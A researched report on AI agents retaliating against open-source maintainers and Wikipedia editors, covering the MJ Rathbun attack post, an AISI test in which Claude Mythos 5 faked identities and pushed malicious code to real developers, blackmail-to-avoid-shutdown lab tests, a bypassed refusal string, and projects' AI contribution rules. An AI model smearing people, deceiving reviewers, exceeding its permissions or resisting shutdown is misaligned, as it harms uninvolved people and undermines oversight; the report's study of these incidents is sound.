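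AI agents have changed the scale of harassment more than its traceability. The people behind the XZ accounts used throwaway addresses without any help from AI, and anonymous harassment is far older than that. Agents remove the labour that used to limit it. Shambaugh argues that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands of people, whereas a human harasser could previously ruin only a few lives at a time. A reader signing as Miss Kitty told him she had deleted a social media page after a stalker flooded it with 300 bots carrying her personal information. Nobody has confirmed her story, but such an attack would not require better software than MJ Rathbun ran on.

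Readers' attention doesn't grow with the number of posts. MJ Rathbun's post became famous largely because it was new, and the thousandth of its kind would get little notice. This reduces the harm to a maintainer's general reputation, but the other harms don't require a wide audience. A post can sit unread for years until a recruiter's chatbot looks up the name, and a campaign like the one against Collin can work even if only the maintainer reads it.

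In his last post on the case, Shambaugh calls personalised harassment "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". The claim that it is effective is the weakest of the three, because it rests mostly on his estimate of a quarter and because the agent didn't get its code merged.

### Was "hit piece" too strong?

Some programmers who discussed the case online thought the agent blogged about everything it did, misunderstood why Shambaugh had refused its code, and sincerely reported what it took to be discrimination. People whose contributions are turned down often write in the same tone, and hardly anyone calls their complaints reputational attacks. The post also contained no accusation of a crime and no private secret. Shambaugh wrote, "I can handle a blog post", and found an angry agent almost endearing, though he added that the right response was terror.

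The insults were fairly mild. But sincerity is a poor defence, because readers who believe a false accusation think less of its target whether or not it was sincere. The agent's own log, which has a "Counterattack" heading, also seems to describe more than a misunderstanding.

A reader named John argued that Shambaugh could have avoided the affair by rejecting the code on its technical merits. But the maintainers needed further discussion to judge those merits, the kind of work Matplotlib's rule was meant to spare volunteers.

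There is better evidence that the attack failed. Shambaugh estimated that about three quarters of the comments he saw did not side with the agent. Many readers of his blog wrote in support, and Actuarial Review, a magazine for actuaries, presented him as a "STEM hero". One less friendly commenter predicted that he would be remembered as the man who shouted at a Chinese chatbot, because his reply had drawn more attention to the quarrel.

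Shambaugh says he was "uniquely well-prepared". He understood how such agents work, had kept his personal information off the internet where he could, and was free to write a long rebuttal on the day of the attack. He says that this worked "for now" and that "the next thousand people won't be ready". The support he received is good evidence that a quick, well-informed reply can beat an attack post, but little evidence of what happens to someone who can't write one. Collin might have struggled to write one in the summer of 2022, when he was unwell, short of time and already apologising to strangers for his slowness.

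## Are other maintainers likely to be attacked?

Other maintainers will probably face attack posts like the one MJ Rathbun wrote about Shambaugh, but there is no good basis for estimating how often. By early December 2026, almost ten months after that post, nobody seemed to have reported another one aimed at an open-source maintainer. The closest later case happened on Wikipedia, where an agent complained publicly about the volunteers who had blocked it. In a British government test in July, another agent used fake accounts to pressure a real maintainer, though no report of the test mentions a smear.

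### The agent that Wikipedia blocked

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia articles, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it used Claude and ran on OpenClaw. One editor posted the string that makes Claude models refuse to continue, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account.

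A blocked account can usually still edit its own talk page, where editors discuss its work. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked it there what its purpose was. The agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect, and the agent responded with a complaint headed "Conduct concerns". It objected to an editor calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and called the string harassment. It also treated the questions about its operator as an attack on a private person. Because the block kept it from posting on the administrators' noticeboard, it asked any uninvolved editor to file the complaint there. It then lost access to the talk page too.

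The agent continued the dispute on its own blog and on Moltbook. In a 12 March post quoted by Gizmodo, it accepted the original decision: "I got blocked. Fair." It objected to what followed, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes it as saying that it was "interrogated about whether I was real enough to have made those choices". It also criticised an editor for posting the string, and Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that on Moltbook it suggested ways to get around the string. The Wikipedian notes that the blog portrayed the editors as hostile but left out the agent's own complaint against them.

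These posts were much milder than MJ Rathbun's. None of the reports describes the agent searching the editors' records for material or inventing motives for them, and the agent conceded that a rule supported them. Wikipedia editors also mostly work under usernames, so a hostile post about one is less likely to turn up when an employer searches for that person's real name.

The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of a financial modelling company. Malwarebytes says he had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. But *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports him as saying that he might have suggested it write about the episode. A Wikipedia editor also found signs on GitHub that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two uses of the string, which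 would explain why the second failed. Jacobs may therefore have influenced the blog posts. Nobody has reported that he suggested the complaint on the talk page.

Another suspected agent on Wikipedia, an account named HermeneuticMind, reacted differently. On 19 March editors reported it for making machine-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. According to The Wikipedian, it simply stopped. MJ Rathbun apparently attacked only one person, although it went on submitting code to other projects, which presumably turned some of it down. By then, its operator had told it to act more professionally.

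### Why few reports are weak evidence

The AI Incident Database groups similar incidents as "variants" under the first one reported, and it accepts variants that nobody has reported elsewhere. In June 2026, it listed no variants of the MJ Rathbun incident. The only incident its editors had marked as similar was Ars Technica's retraction of its article about the case.

On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common. The only example he linked to was Shambaugh's first post, which was then nine months old. If Matias didn't know of a collection, a maintainer who was attacked probably wouldn't know where to report it either.

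The victim might not realise that an agent was responsible. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, but other agents have a reason to hide this. A commentator quoted in ForkLog's report on the Wikipedia case said that some agents avoid revealing themselves because they would be banned. If such an agent smeared a maintainer, the result would look like an angry blog post by a disappointed human contributor.

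Even when an attack is obvious, working out who or what carried it out can take months. In May 2026 hundreds of malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, the main library of add-on software for the Ruby programming language. The RubyGems security team announced the attack almost at once, but Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) did not publish their evidence that OpenAI agents had uploaded the packages until September, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, asked how many more such incidents had yet to be discovered.

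Some maintainers may also say nothing, because answering an accusation brings it more readers. Others may never see the post about them.

The lack of reports is still some evidence that such attacks are not widespread. An agent that wants to force a maintainer to accept its code has to make sure the maintainer sees the attack, as MJ Rathbun did by linking to its post under the closed pull request. Shambaugh's case was widely covered, so a second victim would have recognized the experience and had little trouble interesting a reporter. If agents had attacked dozens of maintainers this way, some would probably have spoken up, but a handful of attacks could easily have gone unnoticed.

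### Tests in which models turned on people

Before February 2026, the main evidence that an agent might act against someone who got in its way came from laboratory tests. Shambaugh compares his case to tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. To avoid being shut down, models in those tests threatened to expose extramarital affairs, leaked secrets and took steps that would have killed someone. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, cautioned that the scenario closed off the models' other options, and that a model without alternatives may do things it would otherwise avoid. This caveat doesn't apply well to MJ Rathbun, which wrote its attack even though it had plenty of other bugs to fix.

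A test in July 2026 was much closer to a maintainer's situation, because part of it spilled over onto the real GitHub. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could hack, using a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small, purpose-built network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safety filters that normally accompany such models. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 therefore had little or no chance of solving the exercise within the rules and, like the models in the 2025 study, had few legitimate options left.

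In the worst run, the model targeted an open-source project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) states that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the model first researched the developers' public profiles. It then endorsed its own code from accounts it controlled and emailed the developers under invented names.

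A GitHub user noticed the malicious code and publicly warned others. The model replied that it had included the code by accident. It also arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent. Constantin quotes it telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". AISI contained the incident within an hour of detecting it and reported no real-world harm.

This agent's methods were more like those of the XZ attackers than MJ Rathbun's. It invented supporters to wear down a reviewer and, as far as the reports show, didn't try to ruin anyone's reputation. But without being told to, it looked up the people who could accept its code and tried to influence them.

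It is harder to judge how often this happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The Record reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 runs. The two counts are compatible if the 43 runs were those that used Mythos 5. Both cover every kind of unsanctioned action, so neither measures how often agents attack maintainers. AISI warned that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

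One possible excuse is that the model thought the developers were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This second finding makes the excuse much less convincing. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

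It is unclear whether newer models will behave better. Constantin reports that Anthropic's newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks, which included creating fake identities, at a higher rate than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A language model simulated the whole outside world in these tests, so no real people were affected, and AISI had again switched off the safety filters.

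All of these exercises gave a model a hacking task or threatened to shut it down, which is very different from rejecting a small speed improvement. A more direct experiment would give several models MJ Rathbun's published SOUL.md, a blog and a closed pull request, and count how many wrote something hostile about the person who closed it.

### Would a mainstream chatbot refuse to write the post?

In his second post, Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write something like the attack if a person asked for it through their websites. He doesn't describe testing this, and whether they refuse probably depends on how the person asks. A reader signing as "ag" objected that people would ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, not a manipulative hit piece. People with genuine grievances often make such requests, and a chatbot that refused them all would be useless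 for writing complaints.

An agent may attack a maintainer without being asked to. If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun's attack arose from its routine of answering comments and blogging. A model trained to recognise harmful requests has less evidence of harm when the attack is a blog post written many steps into an ordinary coding job.

The Wikipedia case shows that a mainstream model will produce at least a mild version of such an attack. TomWikiAssist, which used Claude, wrote a formal complaint and several blog posts about the people who had blocked it. It would be hard to argue that Claude should have refused, since people are allowed to complain about moderators. MJ Rathbun's post began with the same kind of complaint, and a filter would have to detect where it turned into an attack on Shambaugh's character. In the Matplotlib affair, the reported refusals mostly hindered people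 investigating the attack, including Shambaugh and the Ars Technica reporter.

Since MJ Rathbun reportedly switched between several companies' models, its case can't settle whether any particular one would have refused.

### Models that no company can switch off

Refusals by ChatGPT or Claude matter only if the agent uses one of them. OpenClaw runs on the operator's computer, but it can send requests to a model hosted elsewhere, as TomWikiAssist did with Claude. The company that hosts the model can train it to refuse, check requests and answers with separate filters, and close the account of a customer who misuses it.

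Other models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download these weights and run the model themselves. The model will still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse, but it runs without the developer's filters, and the developer can't see the operator's requests, cut off access or recall the copy. An operator who doesn't want the refusals can train the model further to remove them, or look for a copy that someone else has already altered.

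Shambaugh says OpenClaw agents run on a mix of commercial and open models, and that no central actor could shut them down. In his third post, he calls self-regulation by the major AI companies important but says it "won't help us with open-source models running on people's personal computers". He is right. Open models lag behind the best commercial ones, but that offers little protection, because writing a thousand hostile words about a stranger, unlike breaking into a network, does not take a very capable model.

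Local models matter most for deliberate attacks, because someone who wants to smear a maintainer can pick a model that will write the post. An accidental attack could come from a local or a hosted model, since an operator who never reads the agent's posts won't notice whether the model has safeguards.

### Which maintainers meet agents most?

There is no good count of the agents that act through people's accounts. In February 2026 Shambaugh wrote that people had already installed the agent software on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but many of those copies may be idle or only sort their owners' email.

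A household assistant can still cause trouble for strangers. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, he says, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Those messages would have seemed to come from Boyd, just as code that an agent submits through its owner's GitHub account seems to come from the owner. This makes such agents difficult to count.

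Maintainers' own figures on AI contributions mostly include people who use AI as a tool. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, his library for building terminal programs. He also describes an agent that seemed to be working autonomously. Someone had set it to fix all of SwiftTerm's open issues in a separate copy of the code, but never submitted the results.

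Agents and their operators probably favour projects that are well known or look interesting. Neil (2026) complains in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that a job-seeker can now ask Claude to list interesting open-source projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, all without using the projects or caring about them. Popular AI tools attract a lot of this attention. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the AI SDK, a toolkit from Vercel, had almost 800 open pull requests by late June.

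Agents also contact well-known maintainers for reasons other than submitting code. In December 2025, agents from AI Village, a project that lets AI agents pursue open-ended goals, sent prominent open-source figures unsolicited "acts of kindness". Willison considered these a waste of the recipients' time, but much less serious than an attack on someone's reputation.

A "good first issue" like the one MJ Rathbun picked at Matplotlib suits an agent for the same reasons it suits a beginner, so projects that make an effort to help newcomers may attract more agents than other projects do.

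Agents are probably more likely to attack a maintainer if they have their own accounts and blogs and an operator who rarely checks on them. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, so they had no reputation at stake. Neil's job-seekers submit code under their own names and want maintainers to think well of them, so a public quarrel would hurt their chances of finding work. An agent has nothing to retaliate for until a maintainer rejects its code, and on a project with a single maintainer, every rejection comes from the same named person.

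## How did Matplotlib respond to the agent?

Matplotlib's maintainers kept the pull request closed, replied politely to the agent and chose not to ban it straight away. The project has also tightened its rules on AI, though some of the changes may have come before the attack. The public response came from a few volunteers commenting on the pull request, and neither Matplotlib nor NumFOCUS, the non-profit that sponsors it, appears to have published an official statement about the incident.

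### The rules before the attack

Matplotlib tightened its written rules on AI in several steps. In version 3.10.1, from early 2025, its *Contributing guide* only advised people to "be wary" of posting chatbot output as comments. The guide required anyone who used AI to help with code to understand the changes fully and be able to explain why they were correct. The wording was the same in version 3.10.5, and neither version mentions agents.

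By late November 2025, Matplotlib had replaced the advice about comments with the instruction "Do not post". The maintainers also reserved the right to reject low-value contributions that seemed to be AI-generated. The guidance still included nothing about bots or agents. Matplotlib described good first issues as "particularly suited for new contributors" and had no rule against using AI on them.

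The policy included a new paragraph about agents by 23 February 2026, when Golin (2026) copied it into a proposal for another project, the operating system NuttX, to adopt it. The new paragraph made it "strictly forbidden" to post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents. Maintainers could ban people who did so or report them to GitHub. Hoodline's *AI Agent Attack on Matplotlib Maintainer Rattles Silicon Valley* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, described the same ban on 17 February. Matplotlib therefore probably added the paragraph between late November and the week after the attack.

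It is unclear whether the paragraph already existed when Shambaugh closed the agent's pull request. His reply to the agent suggests that it did, because he called the closing "in line with our policy" and described "requiring a human in the loop" as something the project already did. But he could have been relying on the November text, which the pull request would arguably have broken too, because an agent working alone has no person who understands the code and can explain it.

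Shambaugh gave a narrower reason when he closed the request, writing that the task was for human contributors, according to the discussion under the issue. The November guide contained no such restriction, so a contributor who read only the guide could have missed it. Shambaugh later told the agent that either the guide or the comments on the issue would have shown it why Matplotlib wasn't accepting AI contributions for that issue. The comments clearly explained this, but the guide did so only if it already included the paragraph on agents.

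### The current rules

Matplotlib has rewritten the AI section of its *Contributing guide*. The heading has changed from "Restrictions on Generative AI Usage" to "Use of Generative AI", and the section begins by acknowledging that these tools can be helpful. Contributors may use AI to understand existing code, get ideas for a solution, or translate and proofread their own comments. They may not submit output that they don't understand or haven't checked, or use AI to solve problems they couldn't solve without it. Bots and agents may not interact directly with the project, whether by opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting.

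Shambaugh turned the pull request down because an agent had submitted it. Matplotlib now has a stricter rule for good first issues and closes any AI-generated pull request for them, even if a person submits it. The form for new pull requests also has a section where contributors say whether and how they used AI. Newcomers can't open a second pull request until maintainers have merged or closed their first, which would slow down an agent that submits many at once.

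These rules depend on contributors being honest. Shambaugh told Actuarial Review in March that he "totally got lucky", because the agent's website identified it as an agent and its writing was clearly not human. An agent that wrote more naturally and left the disclosure section blank might go undetected. The guide also has no specific rule about retaliation. Maintainers could ban an agent for an attack post under the general clause about harming the community through irresponsible use of AI, or under the project's code of conduct.

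### The replies under the pull request

The agent's link to its attack post surprised the maintainers. Fuqua's *The Agentic Smack-Down* quotes one core developer as writing, "AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, then explained why the project had rejected the agent's code.

Hoffmann wrote that good first issues let new people learn how to work with a project, which an agent doesn't need to do. He also argued that "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code." An agent can produce any number of pull requests with little effort, but a few core developers still have to review them by hand. Matplotlib therefore asks that a person review AI-assisted code before submitting it, so the first check takes the contributor's time instead of the maintainers'.

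The maintainers' workload was already large. Matplotlib credits version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, to 246 authors and 936 pull requests, and maintainers also have to deal with the requests they reject. Shambaugh told Actuarial Review that the project was getting several times as many poor contributions as before, mostly from people using chatbots or agents. Keeping out agents that act alone would therefore have saved the maintainers little time in early 2026. Hoffmann's argument is stronger as a warning about what would happen if such agents became common.

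In a longer reply, Shambaugh wrote that people and AI agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and added, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." He endorsed Hoffmann's explanation and said that speed was only one of the project's goals, along with trust, community health and a manageable amount of review.

He was firmer about the attack post. He wrote that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed" and would be inappropriate in any context, with or without a written policy. In his view, the agent should first have asked for an explanation in a comment. He did not know whether a person had directed the post, but wrote that "responsibility for an agent's conduct in this community rests on whoever deployed it".

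Shambaugh also asked AI agents not to comment on Matplotlib's AI policy. He wrote that the maintainers were still debating the policy and expected to change it as AI improved, but that "unsolicited advocacy from AI agents" did not help. People who disagreed with the policy could still say so. But anyone running agents could fill a policy discussion with comments with little effort, and the maintainers would have the same trouble reading them all as they have with code.

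His last argument was specific to Matplotlib, which exists to show data to people. Its design depends on how human vision works, which is very different from how AI models process images, so he concluded that the project would need human judgement for a long time. This is a good reason to have a person check a new chart style, but it has little to do with the agent's pull request, which changed how the program arranged numbers in memory. Shambaugh acknowledged that many maintenance tasks don't affect what a chart looks like.

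### Moderation without a ban

Shambaugh wrote that the personal attacks "would warrant an immediate ban" under normal circumstances. He didn't ban the agent because nothing like this had happened before and he wanted to see how it developed. A ban would have protected Matplotlib's own discussions but ended a conversation that might have reached the operator. Maintainers can only block an account from their own project, so a ban wouldn't have removed the attack post from the agent's website or stopped the agent from submitting code to other projects.

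The maintainers did use milder measures. Shambaugh had already hidden other bots' comments on the original issue. GitHub collapses hidden comments, but readers can still open them.

A maintainer eventually locked the pull request to public comments. Edwards and Orland report in *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, the retracted Ars Technica article, that the debate had reached 45 comments. Some people had started writing joke commands to see if the agent would obey, including one that told it to become a young motorcycle enthusiast. The jokes carried some risk, because an agent that follows instructions from strangers could also follow a harmful one.

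Hoodline, citing The Register, reports that maintainers removed the offending content. If "the offending content" means the attack post, the claim is probably wrong, because the maintainers did not control the agent's website.

### Should the maintainers have judged only the code?

Some people in the discussion agreed with the agent that the maintainers should have judged its code and ignored who wrote it. As Edwards and Orland describe the argument, Matplotlib's users gain more from a better library than from one whose maintainers save easy improvements for human contributors. This is generally reasonable, because far more people use Matplotlib than will learn from one of its beginner tasks. It is less convincing here because the speedup was so small.

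The code's history was also less impressive than the attack post suggested. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes how the agent first used a script to replace all 52 uses of np.column_stack in 20 files without checking whether each replacement was safe. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately.

One failure involved a table of 19 rows and three columns and a separate list of 19 zeros. The original function adds the list to the table as a fourth column. np.vstack stacks its inputs on top of each other, so it treats the list as a row of 19 numbers, which doesn't fit under rows of three. The agent then limited the change to the three places it considered safe. Human beginners make the same kind of mistake, and the agent corrected it, but the failure shows why somebody has to check such a change carefully even when it looks like a simple replacement.

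Fuqua argues that a contribution is a relationship as well as a piece of code. Someone has to answer the reviewer's questions and fix the code if it causes trouble several releases later. MJ Rathbun would not have been available to do this, because its operator soon shut it down. Human newcomers often disappear after one contribution too, but some become maintainers, which is partly why Matplotlib spends time on beginners.

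The agent's charge of prejudice relies on a principle that Shambaugh accepts. He told Actuarial Review that it would be bad to reject people because of the class of person they belong to, and that it is good when people stand up against it. He doesn't think the same standards apply to "a machine playing a role". Someone who thinks AI systems have interests might disagree, but the post gave no reason to think that closing the request had harmed the agent.

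He doesn't oppose AI-written code in general. In the same interview, he said that AI had helped Matplotlib's core developers work faster and was good at routine code, as long as an expert guided it. Maintainers may use AI on tasks that they keep from agents, which the agent's supporters could call a double standard, but maintainers who use AI still read the result and take responsibility for it. They were asking outsiders to do the same.

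### Should they have given a technical reason?

John, the reader who thought a technical rejection would have avoided the quarrel, also saw a contradiction in what Shambaugh wrote. Shambaugh had defended the issue as a carefully prepared task for beginners, but the maintainers later found the speedup too fragile to merge. John pointed out that a human beginner would have been angry about the wasted time.

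Another reader, Iori, replied that there were two reasons to reject the code, and that a person would at least have learned something from the maintainers' feedback. This answers part of the objection, because a beginner whose change was rejected on technical grounds would still have practised measuring performance and going through a review. But Shambaugh had described this kind of task as a way for beginners to make a real contribution they could be proud of, and a rejected change would not have given them that. John is right that the issue was a poor choice for a beginner, at least in hindsight.

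He is less convincing about the reason Shambaugh should have given. Shambaugh couldn't honestly have cited a technical verdict, because the maintainers hadn't reached one yet. A technical verdict alone would also have wrongly implied that the project would accept a better patch from the agent. The agent might then have come back with new benchmarks, which the maintainers would also have had to review.

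The agent's post mainly complained that Shambaugh had rejected it for being an AI, so a technical rejection might have produced a milder response. Once the maintainers had judged the change on technical grounds, they could have added that judgment to the original explanation with little effort. Doing so would have weakened the claim that prejudice had kept a useful improvement out of Matplotlib.

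### What the polite reply achieved

The maintainers' replies may have prompted the agent's apology, which came the same day. Shambaugh had told the agent exactly what was wrong with its post, and language models tend to apologise when someone corrects them. But the operator's instruction to act more professionally could also explain the apology. There is no way to tell which message led to it, or whether a harsher reply would have been as effective.

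MJ Rathbun apparently attacked nobody else after the polite reply, whereas TomWikiAssist complained about the Wikipedia editors, who had treated it more harshly. This is only weak evidence that courtesy calms an agent down, because the two agents had different operators and instructions.

The reply probably had more effect on human readers. People who read the whole GitHub discussion saw two maintainers calmly explain a decision that the agent had presented as spite, and Shambaugh thought these readers were less likely to side with the agent. An angry reply would have made it easier to believe the agent's description of Shambaugh as an insecure gatekeeper.

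One person who discussed the case online said they would probably have answered as politely as the maintainers did, but out of fear that this agent or others might become more malicious. Shambaugh says he was never afraid of the agent, and he criticised its post plainly. But if other maintainers start being polite to agents because they fear an attack, the agents will have gained some influence over them, even without getting any code merged.

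## What have other projects changed in their contribution rules?

Many open-source projects wrote or tightened rules on AI contributions in 2025 and 2026, mostly because maintainers were getting more poor pull requests than they could review. The attack on Shambaugh seems to have had little influence. Its clearest effect on another project came on 23 February 2026, when Golin called a vote on whether the operating system Apache NuttX should adopt Matplotlib's AI policy.

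### The NuttX vote

NuttX was having trouble with AI pull requests before the attack. On 3 February, a week before MJ Rathbun submitted its code to Matplotlib, Golin asked the NuttX mailing list to agree on a position and listed ten recent pull requests as examples (quoted in full in Cedro, 2026). In most of that week's AI pull requests, contributors claimed that the code had passed tests but included no logs to prove it. When reviewers asked, the contributors said AI had written the pull request and withdrew the claims. Cedro worried about the machines that test every pull request automatically, because NuttX shares them with other Apache projects.

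On 21 February, Matteo Golin wrote that many open-source projects were having trouble with AI pull requests and gave four links in support, including one to Matplotlib pull request 31132. Golin's message didn't mention the attack post, so the case served as another example of unwanted AI code. Golin proposed hiding instructions for chatbots in NuttX's forms and contributing guide, so that contributors who pasted the text into a chatbot and copied back the answer unread would submit a telltale phrase.

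Jean Thomas called this a breach of users' trust and sarcastically asked why NuttX shouldn't also delete Claude Code from contributors' computers. Sebastien (2026) preferred that the project openly state what it allowed. He accepted that cheating would be hard to catch but thought the project should still take a position.

Golin then put Matplotlib's policy to a vote, changing only the name of the discussion forum. The argument was about the last paragraph, which bans posting through bots or agents. Laczen (2026), who signs as Jehudi, found this too strict. Laczen had in mind a workflow where AI writes a pull request, a person reviews it, and a bot submits it. Laczen proposed instead to warn that bots and agents "can lead to low-value PR's or issues" and to let maintainers ban people who posted such PRs or issues.

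Golin refused. He thought the policy already let non-native speakers get help with a description, but he saw no human in the loop when a bot or agent created and submitted the whole pull request. His reply didn't fully address Laczen's workflow, which includes a human reviewer. The stronger objection is that maintainers can't tell from a bot's pull request whether anyone reviewed it. Under Laczen's wording, they would have to read the code and judge its value before rejecting it, which a flat ban makes unnecessary.

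Within about a week the vote had largely turned into a discussion, and nobody appears to have announced a result. In July 2026, Apache NuttX's contributing guide for version 13.0.0 had no section on AI, so the project probably didn't adopt the policy. Under the heading "Zero Trust approach to user testing", the guide does address the invented test results, without mentioning AI, by requiring authors to supply logs from at least one real device.

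### What the rules require

Projects copy much of their wording from one another. SciPy, a library of scientific algorithms, largely based its *AI Policy* on the policy of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. NumPy largely based its own *AI Policy* on SciPy's, and the *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a toolkit for analysing X-ray data, follows NumPy's.

NumPy's AI policy contains the most common rules. Contributors must say which AI tools they used and which code or text is AI-generated, and they must be able to explain everything they submit. They may use AI to translate their messages or correct the grammar, but not to speak for them, since developers who "want to chat with a chatbot" can do so themselves. Agents may not submit pull requests autonomously.

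Projects differ most on disclosure. SunPy, a solar physics library, requires every contributor to fill in a checklist under its *AI Usage* policy. Maintainers don't review a pull request until the checklist is complete, and they may treat repeated failures as a code of conduct violation. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, which apply to the language itself, describe disclosure as appreciated but optional, though authors are expected to explain their changes in their own words. Developers of Debian, a Linux distribution, rejected a ban on LLMs in an August 2026 vote and also left disclosure voluntary, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

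Contributors don't always disclose their AI use truthfully. In *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, a discussion started by j-bowhay, someone from SymPy described a contributor who claimed to have used AI only for advice, although it had plainly written the tests. When the reviewer pointed this out, the contributor deleted their GitHub account. Disclosing AI use can also count against a contributor, as it did for MJ Rathbun.

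Silx forbids AI on issues tagged as easy, because their value is in what a person learns from them. The *AI Tool Use Policy* of Numba, a Python compiler, does the same for good first issues. According to scikit-learn's *Contributing*, the machine-learning library rarely uses the "good first issue" label because such tasks often turn out harder than expected. Matplotlib's supposedly simple speedup also turned out harder than expected.

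A few projects specifically restrict newcomers' use of AI. The developers of mypy, a tool that checks Python code for type errors, are neutral on AI in general but discourage new contributors from using it. They close newcomers' pull requests if a language model wrote most of the code with little human input, because they want contributors who will stay and come to understand the code.

In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake suggested going further and requiring first-time contributors to write their own code. He found that many newcomers gave an issue to a coding agent, so replying to them amounted to "indirectly prompting the llm". Another participant thought maintainers should ask whether someone had made an effort, regardless of whether they were new or had used AI. Others pointed out that SciPy also benefits from people who contribute once, such as a packager who fixes a real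 problem they ran into. The proposed rule might make that person redo finished work. SciPy's published policy does not include this rule.

The disagreement is partly about whether a project should care how its contributors learn. In *Current policy on AI-generated code in NumPy*, a thread begun by Cournapeau (2026), Matthew Brett argued that a project has to think about who will maintain it in five or ten years. It may therefore prefer tools that leave people with a better understanding of the code. Ralf Gommers thought it "incredibly presumptuous" to decide for other people how they should learn, and expected a ban to put off newcomers who already work with AI. Brett is right that a project has an interest in its future maintainers, but a rule for newcomers relies on their own declarations, so it mainly restrains the honest ones.

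Total bans are less common. One project with a ban is felix86, an emulator for running programs on a different kind of processor. Its *Generative AI* bars AI from code, commit messages, art and technical discussions, and anyone who uses AI in the project's community spaces gets a warning and then a ban. By contrast, Meltano, a tool for moving data between systems, welcomes contributions made with coding agents in its guide *Agentic Coding*. By September 2026 the guide's opening also warned that maintainers would close, without review, any pull request that its author hadn't personally reviewed, understood and tested. The opening of a May copy didn't include this warning.

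Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, searched 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found AI policies in 118. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them, while 74% required a human in the loop and 51% required disclosure. The projects that welcomed AI included OpenClaw, the software MJ Rathbun ran on, whose policy calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens". The other 882 projects may have rules in places the search didn't cover, but many probably have no AI policy for maintainers to cite when they reject an agent's code.

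### The load on reviewers

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The increase was moderate or significant for 57.7%. About a quarter called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a major problem, and another third called them a minor one. These figures reflect reviewers' impressions, and people annoyed about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey.

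*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (January 2026) looked at 33,707 pull requests written by agents, all from before the attack. Projects merged 28.3% of them almost immediately. Agents did much worse when a reviewer's feedback called for judgement, and often abandoned the pull request. A maintainer can therefore spend time explaining a problem to an account that never answers, though MJ Rathbun, unusually, came back to argue.

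It is less clear whether written rules reduce this work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which projects that adopted AI policies saw more disclosure and longer review discussions. Reviewers may have been checking the code better, or they may have had to argue about AI use as well as the code.

At EuroPython 2026, a large Python conference, fifteen maintainers from scientific Python and Linux projects discussed AI for more than two hours. The session was run by pyOpenSci, a group that supports scientific software. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that the organisers had expected to hear about review time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human connection. One said, "We need to see the human on the other side." Many of them had enjoyed helping someone fix a first bug and watching that person improve.

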